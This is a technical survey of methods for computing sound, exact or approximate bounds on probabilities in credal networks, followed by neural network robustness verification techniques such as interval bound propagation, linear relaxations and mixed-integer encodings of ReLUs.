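For a variable with p parents and s values, Andrade and Sick's method needs computation proportional to (s + 1)^p. They compare this with s^p · log(s^p) for A/R and, on binary networks, compare their 3^p with 4^p for 2U. For variables with many parents, their method needs more computation than A/R because (s + 1)^p eventually outgrows s^p · log(s^p), although they rank it as needing the least in every case.

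On the polytree that da Rocha and colleagues had used, with three values and three corners, the mean error was 0.08, between the 0.15 of A/R and the 0.01 of A/R+. This comparison is rough. The networks were not the same ones, and Andrade and Sick describe their figure as an absolute error, while the earlier figures were relative. They also tested random binary networks with loops, each with ten variables, and set their errors beside published figures for L2U and IPE:

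| Method | Sure to contain the exact range | 12 edges | 14 edges | 16 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2U | no | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Lower-bound network | yes | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| IPE | yes | 0.068 | 0.189 | 0.161 |

The lower-bound network was clearly the more accurate of the two sound methods. It also works when variables have more than two values, and its error with four values per variable was between 0.06 and 0.07.

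In large networks with loops, even ordinary inference is too slow. Andrade and Sick suggest using approximate algorithms on the extended network, but this loses the guarantee, since an approximation may be too high. Leisink and Kappen's algorithm would preserve the guarantee, because any sound lower bound on a probability in the extended network is also a sound lower bound for the original set of models.

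### Belief functions on credal chains

The extra state N stands for complete ignorance of a variable's value. Dempster–Shafer theory, an older approach to uncertainty, also allows partial ignorance. A mass function distributes a total of one over *sets* of values. Mass on {red, green} means that the value is red or green, with nothing known about which. The belief in an event is the total mass on sets contained in it, and serves as a lower probability. The plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap the event, and serves as an upper probability.

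Sangalli, Krak and De Campos (2025), in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions*, tested whether this richer format gives good outer bounds. They chose chains, in which each variable has at most one parent, because exact bounds are easy to compute there for comparison. If A is the parent of B, the theory gives the lower bound

b(B = b) = Σ m(V) · Π b(b | a)

where the sum runs over all sets V of values of A and the product over the values a in V.

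This formula is not guaranteed to be sound. In one of their examples, A has four values, each with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the lower bounds on b under these values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. A mass function that puts 0.2 on each single value, 0.1 on the first two together and 0.1 on the last two together matches the intervals for A exactly. But it gives a lower bound of 0.54, which is above the true minimum of 0.52.

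Sangalli and colleagues use a mass function that puts mass only on single values, the full set, and the full set minus one value. They prove that the bounds are outer by showing that any of these sets with at least two members contains one of the two values least favourable to b. Some intervals have no such mass function, so the method must first widen them. For a chain of k variables with n values each, the amount of computation is proportional to k · n³.

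The resulting bounds are often loose. In a second example, someone draws a ball from an urn with four colours in uncertain proportions, then flips a coin whose bias depends on the ball's colour. The exact lower probability of heads is 0.328. The method gives 0.253, and a variant that chooses the mass function by linear programming gives 0.286. Fertig and Breese's formula gives 0.306 here, and Tessem's sorted assignment gives the exact value.

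The 1990 formula does better here because it gives all the free probability to the smallest of the lower bounds on heads, 0.2. Belief functions multiply the lower bounds for all the colours in a set, and a product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor. Tessem's step is exact when a variable has one parent and the parent's intervals are the only constraint. Sangalli and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that A/R is never looser than their method on a chain.

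In Sangalli and colleagues' simulations with random intervals, one step of the method made the interval 19% wider than the exact one for binary variables, 49% wider for variables with five values and 60% wider for those with eight. The linear programming variant reduced the excess at eight values to about 32%. Over long binary chains, the excess settled at about 40%, although lower-bound networks are exact on the same chains. Sangalli and colleagues conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be practical outside specific settings. They leave open how the method would perform on networks whose variables have several parents, where Tessem's step is no longer exact either.

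## Exact search and integer programming for credal networks, from 2002

If an outer bound straddles the threshold, it doesn't settle whether the model is robust, and a user who needs an answer has to find the exact lower or upper probability. That value always occurs at some combination of corners of the local credal sets, so trying every combination is a complete method, but it works only for tiny networks. The three-variable network described earlier has 4^18 combinations (about 69 billion), which would take about 19 hours to try at a million per second. A polytree that da Rocha and colleagues used in their tests can have as many as 3^69, or about 8 × 10^32.

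Many of these combinations are redundant. *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (da Rocha and Cozman, 2013; first appeared in 2002) exploits this with an algorithm called separable variable elimination. The algorithm sums out one variable at a time, as in an ordinary Bayesian network, but keeps a set of candidate tables instead of one. After each step, it discards every candidate that is a weighted average of others, since it can reach the extreme values without them.

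Discarding is effective only in low dimensions. When da Rocha and Cozman treated each whole table as a single point in six or more dimensions, they rarely found any to discard. They avoided this problem by handling each row of a table separately, which is valid because the rows vary independently. On a version of Car Starts, an 18-variable polytree from Microsoft Research, the algorithm examined 3,490 candidates out of more than a billion. It still could not solve the three-variable network above, because that network's single child has too many rows to combine.

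### Hardness on polytrees and general graphs

On a polytree, deciding whether an upper probability reaches a given threshold is in NP. The certificate is a choice of corners, which belief propagation can check in polynomial time. The 2002 paper also offered a proof that the problem is NP-hard, based on subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to L. Each integer becomes a root variable with two corners, one with all the probability on zero and the other with all of it on the integer. A chain of further variables adds up the results. The upper probability that the total equals L is one if such a subset exists and zero otherwise.

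This construction does not establish hardness, because every variable needs one value for each possible total, from zero to the sum of the list. An integer with 50 binary digits can be as large as 10^15, so the network may be exponentially larger than the list it encodes. The network stays small only when the integers are small enough to write out every total, and subset-sum is easy in that case. Later papers credit the result to a 2005 proof by de Campos and Cozman that the problem is NP-complete on polytrees.

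Cozman, de Campos, Ide and da Rocha proved in *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks* (2004) that the problem is NP^PP-complete on general graphs. Hardness proofs of this kind often rely on probabilities of exactly zero and one, so they leave open whether realistic models are easier. *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks* (2014) shows that its hardness results, which cover several restricted types of network, hold even when zero probabilities are forbidden.

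### Branch-and-bound over corners

Worst-case hardness does not rule out a search that skips most combinations in practice. Da Rocha and Cozman, in *Inference in Credal Networks with Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2003), describe what they believe was the first search for credal networks that runs until it finds the exact answer. To find an upper probability, it works as follows:

1. Discard the variables that cannot affect the query.
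2. Choose a credal set and create one subproblem for each of its corners. In each subproblem, that set contains only the chosen corner.
3. Compute an outer bound for each subproblem with Tessem's A/R algorithm.
4. Discard a subproblem if its upper bound is no higher than the best probability found so far. Otherwise, split it again.
5. When every credal set has only one corner left, the subproblem is an ordinary Bayesian network. Compute its probability exactly and keep it if it is the best so far.

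Discarding is safe because the A/R bound is at least as high as the probability of every combination left in the subproblem.

Their example has two binary variables, U and V, with an arrow from U to V. The first value of U has probability 0.5 or 0.3 at the corners. The first value of V has probability 0.5 or 0.3 if U takes its first value, and 0.4 or 0.2 if U takes its second. The goal is to find the highest probability of V's first value. The search fixes the corners 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 in turn, reaches a complete model with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45, and then backtracks. Changing the 0.4 to 0.2 gives 0.35, changing V's 0.5 to 0.3 gives at most 0.35, and changing U's 0.5 to 0.3 gives at most 0.43. None exceeds 0.45, so the search ends after visiting seven of the 15 nodes in the full tree.

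Checking robustness may take even less work, because it only requires knowing which side of a threshold the maximum is on. In this example, the bound at the root of the tree is 0.45, so if the probability must stay below 0.46, no splitting is needed to prove that it does.

In the same year, Da Rocha and colleagues replaced A/R with A/R+, which gives tighter outer bounds, and used a local search to find a good allowed model early. The local search starts with one corner from each credal set. It then goes through the sets in turn, picking the corner that gives the highest probability while all other choices stay fixed, until no single change raises the probability. It must stop, because every change raises the probability and there are finitely many combinations of corners. The result is the probability of an allowed model, so it is an inner bound, and the main search can discard any subproblem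 whose outer bound does not exceed it.

The table shows mean results for one query on randomly generated networks that all had the same polytree graph. The first setting had 35 networks, and each of the others had ten.

| Values per variable, corners per set | Combinations | Nodes with A/R | Time with A/R | Nodes with A/R+ | Time with A/R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 2.1 million | 3,357 | 5.4 s | 366 | 0.97 s |
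| 3, 3 | 10.5 billion | 254,559 | 395 s | 7,271 | 17 s |
| 4, 2 | 34 billion | 527,757 | 1,511 s | 37,144 | 584 s |

The tighter bound reduced the number of nodes by a factor of 9 to 35. Search time fell by less because each A/R+ bound takes longer to compute. In the last setting, the time per node rose from about 3 to 16 milliseconds, so the search was only 2.6 times faster with 14 times fewer nodes. The number of nodes also varied widely between networks, and with A/R+ its standard deviation was about as large as the mean or larger.

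For a different query on the same graph, the search found the exact answer after examining 4,634 of 3^50 possible combinations. The local search had come within 0.2% of that answer, and A/R+ within 1.5%. The search took almost no time on the network with 69 billion combinations.

With A/R bounds, three values per variable and three corners per set, however, da Rocha and Cozman found that the search explored almost all of the search tree down to level 12 or 13 of 21 before the bounds began to discard many branches. One query on the same polytree remained unsolved after extensive tests. On a version of Car Starts with 387 million combinations, the search took 1.1 million nodes when it started by splitting the credal sets nearest the query, compared with 4.5 million when it started with the farthest. Da Rocha and colleagues report that the improved algorithm can usually handle polytrees of up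 to ten variables.

If a depth-first search stops early, the best probability it has found is only an inner bound. In tests on the three-value, three-corner networks, the mean error was 0.7% after 30,000 nodes and 0.13% after 150,000. Even with errors this small, an inner bound can't prove robustness, since the true maximum could be on the other side of the threshold. To get an outer bound, the search would have to take the highest bound among all the unsettled subproblems. A breadth-first search keeps all these subproblems and can tighten both bounds as it runs, but da Rocha and Cozman found that it needed too much memory.

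A large network can also be solved in pieces. In one test, da Rocha and Cozman wanted the range of a variable G, but an exact search was practical only as far as its ancestor E. They computed exact intervals for the values of E, replaced everything above E with the largest credal set that fits those intervals, and searched the smaller network. The replacement can only enlarge the set of allowed models, so the result is an outer bound. For one value of G, this bound was [0.091, 0.447], the same as the exact range. A/R gave [0.053, 0.502] on the smaller network and [0.040, 0.524] on the original.

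### Multilinear programs

Another approach is to write the whole inference as an optimisation problem and pass it to a general-purpose solver. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks* did this for credal networks in 2004. The full sum for a probability is usually too long to write out. Even in a chain of five three-valued variables, A → B → C → D → E, the probability of one value of E is a sum of 81 products, each of five table entries. The paper therefore adds an unknown for each intermediate probability, such as p(b) = Σ p(b | a) · p(a), which reduces the chain to 30 products of two quantities each. The result is a multilinear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are linear in each unknown when the others are held fixed.

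The solver uses a method that Sherali and Tuncbilek published in 1992. It replaces each product xz with a new variable w and adds linear constraints that the true product must satisfy. Suppose x lies in [l, u] and z in [m, v]. Neither x − l nor z − m can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

w ≥ mx + lz − lm

The other three pairings of limits give another lower constraint and two upper ones. The problem becomes a linear program, and because this is a relaxation of the original, its optimum is an outer bound. The constraints force w to equal xz when x is at either end of its interval, but allow some error in between. The solver picks the product with the largest error, cuts the range of one of its variables in two, and solves both halves. This is also a branch-and-bound search, but it splits ranges of probabilities instead of choosing corners.

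The paper tested the method on networks with loops, ten of each type. The method's error is the average width of the interval that contained the exact upper probability when the solver stopped. On densely connected ten-variable networks, the error was 0.05% with binary variables and 0.33% with three-valued ones, while the errors of A/R++ were between 30 and 60 times as large. On networks with the Alarm network's structure, the method's error was 1.1% with binary variables and 2.6% with three-valued ones.

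The linear programs grew quickly, reaching about 213,000 constraints for networks of ten densely connected variables with four values each. The solver could not solve half of these networks within an hour. For the larger types of network, it examined only one to three subproblems on average, so almost all of the improvement came from the relaxation rather than the search.

### De Campos and Cozman's integer program

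The constraints on w are exact when one of the two factors is at an end of its interval. De Campos and Cozman (2007), in *Inference in Credal Networks Through Integer Programming*, formulated the problem so that this always happens. Their method ensures that every product contains an entry from one of the network's tables, then replaces that entry with a choice between known corners.

The rewriting starts at the top of the network and works down. At each step, it expresses the probability of the query in terms of one more variable, and drops earlier variables that no longer make a difference. Consider again the warning light that comes on with probability 0.9 when two sensors agree and 0.1 when they disagree. Let s and r be the probabilities that the two sensors read high, each between 0.4 and 0.6. The probability that the light comes on is

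q = s · h + (1 − s) · k

where h = 0.1 + 0.8r is its probability if the first sensor reads high, and k = 0.9 − 0.8r is its probability if that sensor reads low. Each product in q has one factor from the first sensor's table and one new unknown. The definitions of h and k are already linear because the light's own table is known exactly.

The next step introduces a binary variable for each corner of the first sensor's credal set. Let b₁ equal 1 if s is 0.4 and b₂ equal 1 if s is 0.6, with b₁ + b₂ = 1. Then s = 0.4b₁ + 0.6b₂, and

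q = 0.4b₁h + 0.6b₂h + 0.6b₁k + 0.4b₂k

Limiting s to its corners does not change the answer, since the extremes occur there anyway. What remains are products of a number x between 0 and 1 and a binary variable b. Each one becomes a new variable y with the constraints

max(0, x − 1 + b) ≤ y ≤ min(x, b)

These are four linear inequalities, since y must be at least each number on the left and at most each number on the right. If b = 0, they force y to be 0. If b = 1, they force y to equal x. In both cases y = xb, so the problem is now a mixed-integer program with linear constraints and the same optimum as the original.

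For a conditional probability t = p(query, evidence) / p(evidence), the equation p(query, evidence) = t · p(evidence) multiplies two unknowns. De Campos and Cozman write out the calculation of p(evidence) a second time with every intermediate quantity multiplied by t. In the last step, t multiplies only table entries, so the same replacement works. They also show how to reduce the number of binary variables by numbering the corners in binary, so a set with eight corners needs three instead of eight.

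A standard solver first drops the requirement that the binary variables be whole numbers. This gives a linear program, whose outer bound can be very loose. In the warning light example, setting b₁, b₂, h and k all to 0.5 lets each y take any value between 0 and 0.5, so q can be anything from 0 to 1. Adding two equations narrows this range to [0.4, 0.6]. The two products that contain h must add up to h, because b₁ + b₂ = 1, and the two that contain k must add up to k. The solver then branches by fixing b₁ at 0 or 1. Each case is an exact linear program and gives the true range of [0.484, 0.516].

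A solver stopped early still gives an outer bound. When it is maximising, any combination better than the best one found must be in a subproblem that is still open, so the true maximum cannot exceed the larger of the best value found and the highest relaxed optimum among the open subproblems. If this bound is below the threshold, it proves robustness even though the exact maximum remains unknown.

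De Campos and Cozman tested the program on 20 random polytrees with three-valued variables and up to three corners per credal set, using a 2.8 GHz processor and the commercial solver CPLEX.

| Polytrees | Variables relevant to the query | Binary variables in the program | Time | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with 50 nodes | 15 to 25 | 20 to 84 | 0.2 to 60 s | 23 to 2,743 |
| 10 with 100 nodes | 21 to 28 | 39 to 95 | 0.5 to 1,095 s | 232 to 333,809 |

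The solver found the exact answer every time, on larger networks than earlier exact algorithms could handle. The sizes in the first column overstate the difficulty, because at most 28 variables affected any query. The number of binary variables also predicted solving time poorly. One polytree with 60 binary variables took half a second, while another with 40 took almost five minutes. The slowest case needed 89,560 search nodes, fewer than the 333,809 needed by a faster case that took 629 seconds.

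On a polytree, the program's size is polynomial in the size of the network. On graphs with loops, it can grow exponentially with the path-width, a measure of how far the graph is from being a simple path. For a densely connected network of ten binary variables, the program had 120 binary variables and about 1,500 constraints. For a version of the Alarm network with four corners per credal set, it had 322 binary variables and about 65,000 constraints. De Campos and Cozman considered these programs too large to solve exactly. The multilinear method of 2004 was more useful for such networks because it at least produced narrow outer bounds.

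### Local search by linear programming

Both the corner search and the integer program need a list of the corners of every credal set. Experts often describe a credal set by inequalities instead, such as "the first value is at least twice as likely as the second", and converting these to corners can take a great deal of computation. Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Updating Credal Networks*, note that an eight-dimensional set defined by 729 inequalities can have between 5,000 and 12 billion corners.

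ApproxLP, an algorithm by Antonucci, Polpo de Campos and colleagues (2015) in *Approximate credal network updating by linear programming with applications to decision making*, works directly with the inequalities and is closely related to the 2003 local search. It fixes the tables of all variables except one, which makes the problem linear in the remaining table, and finds the best allowed table with a linear program. It repeats this for each variable in turn until no table can be improved. For conditional probabilities, which are ratios, a standard change of variables turns each step back into a linear program. Mauá and Cozman (2020), in *Thirty years of credal networks*, note that the method is efficient on networks of low treewidth and report that it was more accurate than other approximate methods in preliminary experiments.

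ApproxLP cannot certify robustness, however accurate it is on average. Each step computes the query's probability under one allowed model, so the final interval is an inner bound, which can be narrower than the true interval. The search can also stop at a model that can't be improved by changing any single table, even if changing two together would improve it.

This can happen with the warning light. Suppose each sensor now reads high with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, and the light must come on with probability at most 0.55. If the search starts with both sensor probabilities at 0.4, the light comes on with probability 0.516. Raising either sensor's probability alone makes agreement less likely, so the search stops there and finds no violation. But if both probabilities are 0.7, the sensors agree with probability 0.58 and the light comes on with probability 0.564. Starting the search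 in the middle of the intervals would have found this violation, but users cannot know in advance which starting points are good. Any violation that ApproxLP does find is real.

### An approximation with a guaranteed error

Mauá and colleagues developed an approximate method that limits its error, and published the full version as *Updating Credal Networks is Approximable in Polynomial Time* (2012). It builds on an exact algorithm that keeps a list of candidates while summing out variables. In the final step, each candidate is a pair of numbers (p, q), where q is the probability that the evidence occurs and the query is true, and p is the probability that the evidence occurs and the query is false. The conditional probability of the query is q / (p + q), which rises with q and falls with p, so the algorithm can discard a candidate if another has a q at least as large and a p at least as small.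 At earlier steps, p and q are tables, and the comparison must hold for every entry.

The list can still grow exponentially. To prevent this, the approximate version also merges candidates that are nearly equal. It divides the range of possible values into bands whose upper ends are α times their lower ends, and keeps only one candidate from any group whose entries all fall in the same bands. For a network of n variables and a chosen error ε, it sets α = 1 + ε/(4n). Merging changes p and q by a factor of at most α each time. Over the whole calculation, the ratio p/q changes by a factor of at most α^(2n), which is no more than 1 + ε when ε is at most 2. If the true upper probability is x*, the returned value x therefore satisfies

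x* / (1 + ε) ≤ x ≤ x*

The returned value x comes from an allowed model, so it is an inner bound on the true maximum x*. The guarantee also implies that x* is at most (1 + ε)x, which is an outer bound. If ε = 0.1 and x = 0.40, for example, x* is at most 0.44. Because the error is relative, the bound is tightest in absolute terms when the probability is small, as failure probabilities usually are.

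The running time is polynomial in the size of the network and in 1/ε, but only if both the treewidth and the number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. Mauá and Cozman note that no such guarantee is possible for variables with arbitrarily many values unless P equals NP. Even within these limits, the exponent in the proven bound on the running time is more than twice the number of entries in the largest table the calculation produces. A table over three binary variables has eight entries, which gives an exponent above 16.

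Mauá and colleagues compared the exact and approximate versions with the 2007 integer program on random networks, giving each method 12 hours and 2 GB of memory per problem. The approximate version was about as fast as the exact one. Each credal set contained whole tables, so the rows of a table varied together. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with ε = 0.1 for the approximate version.

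| Graph | Nodes | Values per variable | Tables per set | Exact | Approximate | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytree | 10 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Polytree | 20 | 4 | 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Polytree | 20 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Unrestricted | 20 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 96 | 46 |
| Unrestricted | 30 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 30 | 3 |

The integer program was usually far behind, although it solved more of the 20-node polytrees with four tables per set. Mauá and colleagues suspected that numerical problems in the solver had hurt its performance. It solved none of the 20-node polytrees with two tables per set, despite its success on 100-node polytrees in 2007, but the two sets of tests differed. The later tests fixed the value of every leaf and asked about a root, so most or all of the network mattered to the answer, and the variables had four values instead of three. In their 2020 review,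 Mauá and Cozman concluded that the integer program had not produced leading results and that solvers could not yet match the specialised algorithms.

### The most probable explanation and learned bounds

Choosing corners can also be expressed as choosing values in an ordinary Bayesian network. Da Rocha and Cozman describe a transformation by Cano, Cano and Moral that gives each credal set an extra parent, whose value selects one of the corners. An upper probability is then found by summing over the other unobserved variables and then maximising over the extra parents. Maximising over every unobserved variable instead gives the most probable explanation (MPE), the most likely complete outcome given the evidence. A candidate solution is easier to check in this case, because the probability of a complete outcome is a product of table entries, but finding the best outcome is still NP-hard.

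Branch-and-bound is also a standard method for MPE. It assigns values to variables one at a time and discards a partial assignment when an upper bound shows that no completion can beat the best outcome found so far. The bounds often come from mini-bucket elimination. Eliminating a variable exactly means maximising the product of all factors that contain it, which may create a table too large to store. Mini-bucket elimination instead divides these factors into smaller groups and maximises each group separately. The product of the separate maxima is at least as large as the true maximum, so the bound is sound. It can be loose because different groups may use different values of the same variable, much as interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a parameter as independent. Larger groups give tighter bounds, but the time and memory required grow exponentially with the size of the largest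 group.

In *Learning to Bound* (October 2026), Vyas, Dong and colleagues proposed training a neural network to predict the tighter bounds. For each graphical model, they generated 20,000 partial assignments and computed a bound for each with large groups, which took half a second to five minutes per assignment. The trained network predicts a bound in milliseconds. Its weights and input encoding ensure that the predicted bound never rises when the search assigns another variable.

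Raw predictions are often too low, and on one Bayesian network only 47% of them were valid upper bounds. Vyas and colleagues therefore add a correction based on the errors on assignments held out from training. The correction is large enough to cover a chosen share γ of those errors, such as 95% or 99.9%, and is computed separately for six ranges of the number of assigned variables.

The corrected bounds can still fail, so a search that uses them is not guaranteed to be exact. Each bound is valid with probability at least γ for a partial assignment drawn in the same way as the held-out ones. The search selects its assignments differently, and every bound on the path to the best outcome must be valid. If a path had 100 nodes and each bound failed independently with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%. A single bound that is too low can make the search discard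 the best outcome and report a worse one as optimal. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to individual nodes and not to whole paths.

Even the guarantee for individual nodes is weaker in the version Vyas and colleagues use. Separate corrections could make the bound rise when the search moves from one range to the next, so they reduce some corrections, which may then no longer cover the chosen share of errors. With a target of 95%, only 17% of the bounds were valid on one grid-shaped model and 33% on another. They attribute the 17% to the allowed error rate and small samples, but a 5% allowance cannot explain an 83% failure rate. With a target of 99.9%, at least 99% of the tested bounds were valid on each of the 30 models.

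The learned bounds helped the search find good outcomes. On large, densely connected models, the best outcome after ten minutes usually scored between 1% and 6% higher than with a mini-bucket bound that is quick to compute, although some results after one minute were much worse. The probability of any outcome found this way is a valid lower bound on the maximum, but the outcome is not proved optimal if the search used a learned bound to discard any branches. A solver can keep its guarantee by using learned bounds only to choose which branches to explore first, and sound bounds to decide which to discard.

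## Neural network verification, from 2017

Exact methods for credal networks could handle only a few dozen variables. From about 2017, researchers developed outer bounds and exact search to verify neural networks with thousands or millions of parameters. Later work applied these tools to probabilistic models.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds fixed constants called biases, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A classifier has one output for each class and chooses the class with the largest output. To prove that a classifier is robust on an image, a verifier must show that the correct class keeps the largest output for every altered image in a box around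 the original.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) applies interval arithmetic to one layer at a time. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, set out its rules. Suppose the numbers entering a layer lie between the vectors l and u, and the layer has weights W and biases b. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries replaced by zero, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries replaced by zero. The results then lie between

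lower bound: W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The split is needed because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest product. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The bounds are sound for the same reason as in Tessem's A/R algorithm.

For each neuron in the first layer, the bounds before the ReLU are exact, since each input occurs only once in its formula. In later layers, neurons depend on the same inputs, and the dependency problem returns. A network with two neurons is enough to show it:

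h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

This network clips x to the range from 0 to 1, as a model might to keep its output a valid probability. If x is between −1 and 5, IBP gives [0, 5] for h₁ and [0, 4] for h₂, so its interval for y is [−4, 5]. The lower end combines h₁ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0, with h₂ = 4, which requires x to be 5.

### Linear relaxations

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid much of this looseness by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the network's inputs instead of two fixed numbers. The contributions of two neurons that depend on the same input can then partly cancel.

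Linear layers need no approximation. A ReLU needs none either if its input z always has the same sign, because it then returns either z or zero throughout. A neuron is called unstable if the interval [l, u] for z contains both negative and positive numbers. Its output h then satisfies

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper bound is the straight line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the interval. DeepPoly sets α to either 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines.

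These methods bound an output by working backwards from it. They replace each neuron in the last hidden layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of its coefficient, and repeat this for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its minimum over a box is easy to find because each input is at one end of its interval.

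In the clipping network, DeepPoly's rule gives h₁ ≥ x, and the upper line for the second neuron gives h₂ ≤ (2/3)(x + 1). Therefore

y ≥ x − (2/3)(x + 1) = x/3 − 2/3

which is never below −1 for the allowed x. The corresponding upper bound is 2.

A later method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the bound is sound whenever the optimiser stops. Here the best slope for the lower bound is 2/3, which cancels the terms in x and leaves y ≥ −2/3. For the upper bound, a slope of 5/6 on the second neuron gives y ≤ 5/3.

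| Method | Bounds on y | Width |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−4, 5] | 9 |
| Linear bounds, fixed slopes | [−1, 2] | 3 |
| Linear bounds, optimised slopes | [−0.67, 1.67] | 2.33 |
| Exact range | [0, 1] | 1 |

Tighter bounds take more computation. IBP makes one forward pass, fixed-slope methods also work backwards from each layer they bound, and α-CROWN repeats the backward calculations at every optimisation step.

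Linear bounds can use a relation between inputs only if the description of the inputs preserves it. Le and colleagues verified a network that reconstructs images sent by radio, where the channel can rotate the phase of every transmitted symbol by the same small unknown angle. They added the rotation to the network as an extra linear layer, so the verifier had to vary only the two numbers that describe it. A separate interval for each symbol would have allowed every symbol to rotate differently. Compared with separate intervals, the extra layer lowered the median bound on the reconstruction error by up to 41%. With angles of up to 10 degrees, it raised the number of cases they could certify from 19 to 192.

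Even the best slopes leave the bounds on the clipping network loose. The values x = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2/3 satisfy the constraints on each neuron, although the network computes h₂ = 0 when x = 0. They give y = −2/3, so no method that uses only these constraints can prove a higher lower bound. Relaxing both neurons together could exclude this point. The smallest convex set containing every combination of x, h₁ and h₂ that the network can produce gives the exact range of y, [0, 1], but describing such sets becomes impractical as the number of neurons grows.

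### Encoding a ReLU with one binary variable

Exact solvers need a description of the ReLU that leaves no gap. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a binary variable a for each unstable neuron, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, so z cannot be negative because h cannot be. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. Since the rest of the network is linear, checking whether an allowed input changes the predicted class becomes a mixed-integer program. De Campos and Cozman had used the same technique for credal networks.

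The limits l and u must be known before the solver starts, and their tightness largely determines how long it takes. If they show that z cannot change sign, the neuron needs no binary variable. Otherwise, the solver relaxes the problem by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives exactly the upper line used by CROWN and DeepPoly. Looser limits raise this line and make the solver's bounds worse. In the clipping network, using limits of −100 and 100 for both neurons would lower the relaxed bound on y from −0.67 to −49.5.

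Tjeng and colleagues computed these limits in stages, first using interval arithmetic, then solving linear programs for the neurons whose sign was still uncertain. They measured the effect of each choice by removing one at a time while checking a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1.

| Method | Mean time to compute limits | Mean time to solve | Mean search nodes |
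|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for every neuron | 7.7 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 |
| Limits valid for any image, not just the allowed changes | 1.5 s | 56 s | 650 |

With the full method, at least half the images needed no search nodes. The limits that were valid for any image could be reused, but computing them took a further 3,593 seconds, which the table excludes. Using these limits made the average solving time about 700 times as long, because many more neurons could apparently have either sign.

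The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, the leading exact verifier at the time, at finding the smallest change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. It could handle networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For 4.38% of the test images, it found an altered version that the digit classifier in the table got wrong, and it proved the classifier robust on all the others. No one had previously determined this percentage exactly for an MNIST classifier with this kind of change.

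### Branch-and-bound on ReLU signs

A verifier can also run its own search instead of passing the problem to a general-purpose solver. It splits the problem on an unstable neuron into two subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and the other with z ≤ 0. The ReLU is linear in each, so the bounds usually improve. Da Rocha and Cozman used the same kind of search for credal networks, but they branched on corners instead of signs and computed bounds with A/R instead of linear bounds.

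Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proves that the search is sound. The two subproblems together cover every case of their parent, so settling both settles the parent.

The search is also complete. A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k combinations of signs. Once all the signs are fixed, the network is linear over the remaining inputs, so a linear program can decide the case exactly. By contrast, splitting the range of an input may never finish when the requirement holds with no margin, as in the alarm example.

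In the clipping network, one split on the sign of x − 1 is enough to find the exact range of y. If x is at least 1, both neurons are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. If x is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = ReLU(x), which lies between 0 and 1.

In a network with many inputs, a smaller box usually cannot express a sign constraint. The β-CROWN method, published in 2021, includes these constraints in the linear bounds. When z is not negative, y is at least y − βz for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on y − βz is also a lower bound on y. The method adjusts the β values along with the slopes. It doesn't need a linear programming solver, so it can process many subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

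### Hardness, with and without random noise

The number of sign combinations can double with each unstable neuron, and every known method needs a long search in some cases. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification is NP-hard.

Solving a linear program with the constraints above for every neuron takes polynomial time. If its bounds were exact for every network, verification would also take polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The same is true of any other relaxation solvable in polynomial time, including one that considers several neurons together.

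Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a simple construction that shows where the hardness comes from. It starts with a logical formula of m clauses, each containing three variables or their negations. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for every variable and four ReLUs for every clause. Its largest possible output is

(m − k) / 3

where k is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The output can reach m/3 only if some assignment satisfies the whole formula, so an exact verifier could solve 3-SAT.

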